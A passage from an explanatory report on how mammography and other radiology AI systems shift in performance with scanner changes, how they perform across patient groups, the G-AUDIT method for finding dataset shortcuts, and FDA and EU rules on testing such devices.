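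The recall rate on the newer Hologic model was 1.7 times the rate on the older one, which doesn't quite support Kelly and colleagues' statement that changes in machine type doubled the rate. Several other things had also changed in the trial. The researchers had set the initial thresholds on images from about 2016, and by 2023 human readers were recalling fewer healthy women, especially at service 2.

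### What the NHS study found for patient groups

The study found no systematic disadvantage for any demographic group. Using the older images, the researchers compared the system with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and the deprivation of the area where each woman lived. The system generally did at least as well as the reader, and it was particularly good at detecting cancer in women over 65.

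In two groups, the researchers could not rule out that the system's detection rate was more than 5 percentage points below the reader's, the limit they had set in advance. Among women in the most deprived tenth of areas, the system's detection rate was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the system's rate was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer out of 21.

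Neither result is good evidence of bias, but the small groups also weaken the reassuring results. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the study's own rate of about eight such cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many would take roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

The comparison also differs from the fairness gap used elsewhere in this report because it measures the system against a human reader within each group. If both missed more cancers in Asian women than in White women, the system would still pass. The researchers did compare calibration directly between groups and found no worrying differences. The system somewhat overestimated risk in Asian women and in women aged 50 to 59, but mostly at thresholds outside the range chosen for the services.

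The researchers left out women counted as healthy who had no later negative screen to confirm it. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances make regular screening difficult. Similar exclusions could matter in the United States. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* reports that non-White patients there were less likely than White patients to follow up after a scan happened to show a lung nodule.

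The group results come from the older images, two thirds of which were taken on the Lorad Selenia. The London trial, where the recall rate had risen, was too small to compare groups. So the study supports equal performance under the earlier conditions but can't confirm it after the change. Google developed the system and employs some of the paper's authors.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

Another product, Mia, had already proved sensitive to equipment at a screening centre in Aberdeen. Researchers ran Mia, made by the British company Kheiron, on mammograms from 55,916 women screened there between 2016 and 2019. All five of the centre's machines were Selenia Dimensions, the newer of the two Hologic models in the NHS study. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the centre had recalled.

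The company then calculated a threshold for the centre, which revealed that Mia's monthly recall rate rose from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39% after a machine's software was upgraded. Four of the five machines were upgraded, at different times, and the rise on each coincided with its upgrade. Mia had not changed, and the first reader's recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout.

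Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0% with separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade. On the images not used to set these thresholds, it detected 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), the same centre used a later version of Mia during routine screening of 10,889 women. The centre paused changes to its machines during the study because of its earlier experience. The company advised recalibrating Mia first, but there wasn't time to do this and get it approved, so the researchers kept the old thresholds. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, up from 13.0%. The researchers suggest the rise could be natural variation or the result of a software change on the machines between the two studies.

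Human readers kept most of these flags from turning into recalls. They reviewed 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but routine reading had not recalled, called back 55 of them, and found 11 additional cancers. This extra review adds reading work and protects women from scores that are too high, but not from scores that are too low, because images that Mia doesn't flag never receive it.

### Lower scores on one machine in Switzerland

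Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found scores that were too low in a Swiss screening programme. They ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, which scores each case from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on General Electric and 3 on Philips, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women.

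The researchers first set one threshold for all three machines, at the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They then set a separate threshold for each machine in the same way.

| | Siemens | General Electric | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Women flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
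| Cancers detected, separate threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Women flagged, separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

With the shared threshold, the system would have missed 12 of the 35 cancers imaged on the Philips machines. Human readers had missed two, so most of these cancers were visible in the images.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the system performed poorly on the Philips machines even with a separate threshold, and that a programme might have to stop using it on them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the system gave lower scores to Philips images. With separate thresholds, the system also raised the fewest false alarms on Philips images, and its average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6%, against 87.7% on Siemens and 86.8% on General Electric. With so few cancers, chance could easily explain a gap of this size. The researchers also chose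 and tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to overstate performance.

They reported no error rates by age or ethnicity, but the figures show how a gap between patient groups could arise. Suppose Philips machines image 70% of the cancers in one group and 30% in another, and Siemens machines image the rest. At the shared threshold, the system would detect 73% of the cancers in the first group and 83% in the second. The mechanism is the same as in the earlier two-machine example, and the gap is about as large.

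### Shortcut or unfamiliar images

A shortcut could produce shifts like these. Suppose cancer was more common in Google's training data among images that look like those from the newer Hologic machine. By the formula for training odds, the system would multiply the odds of cancer by the same factor for every such image. If scores follow bell curves that match the system's AUROC of 0.978, a factor of about 2.4 would raise the recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%. AUROC within each machine would stay the same.

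But acquisition shift can have the same effect without any link between machine and cancer in the training data. A new machine may make normal tissue look brighter or sharper, and so more like the tumours the system was trained on. If this affects all images about equally, AUROC again stays the same. A stable AUROC and the success of a new threshold are therefore consistent with both explanations.

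The Aberdeen upgrade narrows the possible explanations, because the machines, the readers and the population stayed the same. The mix of women is unlikely to have changed on four separate dates. Mia can't have learned that cancer is more common in images from the upgraded software unless its training data included such images. It could still have treated them like images from another type of machine whose training images had more often shown cancer.

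Unfamiliarity with Philips images is the more likely explanation for the Swiss result. An executive of iCAD, which makes ProFound AI, told the researchers that most of the system's training images came from Siemens, General Electric and Hologic machines. If Philips images were rare in training, the system had little chance to learn how often they showed cancer.

To settle the question, a developer would have to publish how common cancer was on each machine in the training data, then retrain the system with the link between machine and cancer removed, as Zech and colleagues did for hospitals and pneumonia. A screening service can correct a uniform shift with a new threshold whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when the service wants to predict what will happen with the next machine. Balancing the training data would remove a shortcut, but if the problem is unfamiliar images, the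 system needs examples from the new equipment.

Machine settings can also affect groups of women differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 11 research models, and an ensemble that combined them, on 28,278 mammograms. Sensitivity varied by up to 10 percentage points and specificity by up to 5 with differences in settings and breast thickness. Higher X-ray exposure made the ensemble raise more false alarms but had no clear effect on radiologists. Because thicker and denser breasts generally need more exposure, a system that reacts to exposure may make more errors in women with a particular build, even if all of them are scanned on the same machine.

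A study led by Derek Nguyen of Duke University found that false positives from a mammography system authorised in the United States varied with patients' race and age, Healthcare in Europe reported. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the NHS finding on demographic groups, because the NHS study mainly compared the system with a human reader within each group, whereas Nguyen's study looked for differences between groups of women. Using the same threshold for all groups can produce differences between them, as it did in the audits of chest X-ray models.

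### Ranking possible shortcuts before training

Developers could check a dataset for likely shortcuts before training a model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, developed a method called G-AUDIT to do this. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which was limited to images.

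The method gives each recorded attribute, such as age or type of scanner, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known

In this report's first example, recognising the portable machine reduced the average loss from 0.58 to 0.42. The machine's utility is therefore 0.16 before G-AUDIT adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.

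Detectability measures how well a network can recognise the attribute from the image. The steps are:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and apply it to the part left out.
3. Repeat until every image has a prediction.
4. Calculate how much the predictions reveal about the true attribute.

If the disease changes the image, researchers carry out these steps separately for ill and healthy patients, so that signs of the disease don't count as signs of the attribute.

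An attribute that scores high on both measures is a candidate shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, each labelled "malignant" or "benign".

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
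| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images, so the network must have detected the original dimensions from other traces. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic an image came from. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but was not associated with malignancy in this dataset, so it would not have helped a model as a shortcut.

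To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network could always detect and linked it to the label about as strongly as the riskiest real attributes were. When they reversed the link in the test images, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and a new hospital would rarely reverse a link completely.

The researchers also tried G-AUDIT on two datasets without images. In 5,201 extracts from doctors' notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, the clinical department had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. In 34,386 intensive care records, used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. The researchers did not test the method on X-rays or other radiology images.

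Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would automatically find shortcuts such as chest drains, but this would work only in datasets that record which patients had them. The two scores also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real risk factor, as the researchers acknowledge, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the list.

G-AUDIT would have been of limited use for the machine upgrades described above. It can identify a link between scanner and disease in the training data, but it can't measure the utility of a scanner or software version missing from that data.

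### How often products come with results by patient group

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) searched for published tests of commercial radiology products and found 545 studies of 252 products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age band or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance in each group. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, which leaves 200 without such evidence.

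Results by race or ethnicity were the rarest, with eight studies giving both patient numbers and performance for these groups. Reporting was most common for chest X-ray products, at 30% of studies. It did not clearly improve over time, and manufacturer-sponsored studies were about as likely as others to report results by group.

They use a simple formula to show how much an overall figure can hide:

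lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

If a product detects 84% of disease overall in a test where 47% of patients are women, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. This is a lower limit rather than an estimate, because it assumes that all the missed cases were in women. It is exact only if women make up 47% of the patients who have the disease, since healthy patients don't affect sensitivity. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero.

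Publishing more results by group is not enough if the studies are too small. Walston and colleagues calculated that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis products probably had too few patients to compare men and women reliably. Comparisons between racial groups would usually need even larger datasets.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, instead searched for registered clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices had a linked trial, including three of the 1,059 radiology devices. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three included race or ethnicity. Most of the trials took place at single academic centres or in well-funded health systems, so they provide little evidence about performance elsewhere.

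These numbers probably understate the evidence, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, which can miss a trial that began after authorisation. Many of the other devices have also been tested, in accuracy studies like those that Walston and colleagues collected.

The FDA's public summaries often omit basic information about the test patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The summaries gave patients' sex for 43.5% of the devices and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. A hospital that wants to know whether a product was tested on patients like its own would often have to ask the manufacturer.

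### What regulators ask for

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that weak evidence for an older device can therefore carry over to its successors. FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them. Nguyen told Health Imaging that the FDA does not require diverse datasets for validation either (*Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads*).

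In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers test AI devices on data that represent the intended patients and report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by setting duties for developers of high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers must use sufficiently representative data, account for the setting where the system will be used, and check the data for biases that could harm health. They must also monitor the system after sale and, where appropriate, tell users how well it performs for specific groups. Under the act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices only from August 2027. Neither the act nor the FDA's draft sets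 a maximum difference in error rates between groups.

The FDA allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In principle, a plan could cover resetting a device's threshold after new scanners shift its recall rate. Kelly and colleagues think continuous monitoring will need such plans, among other support. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 had one.
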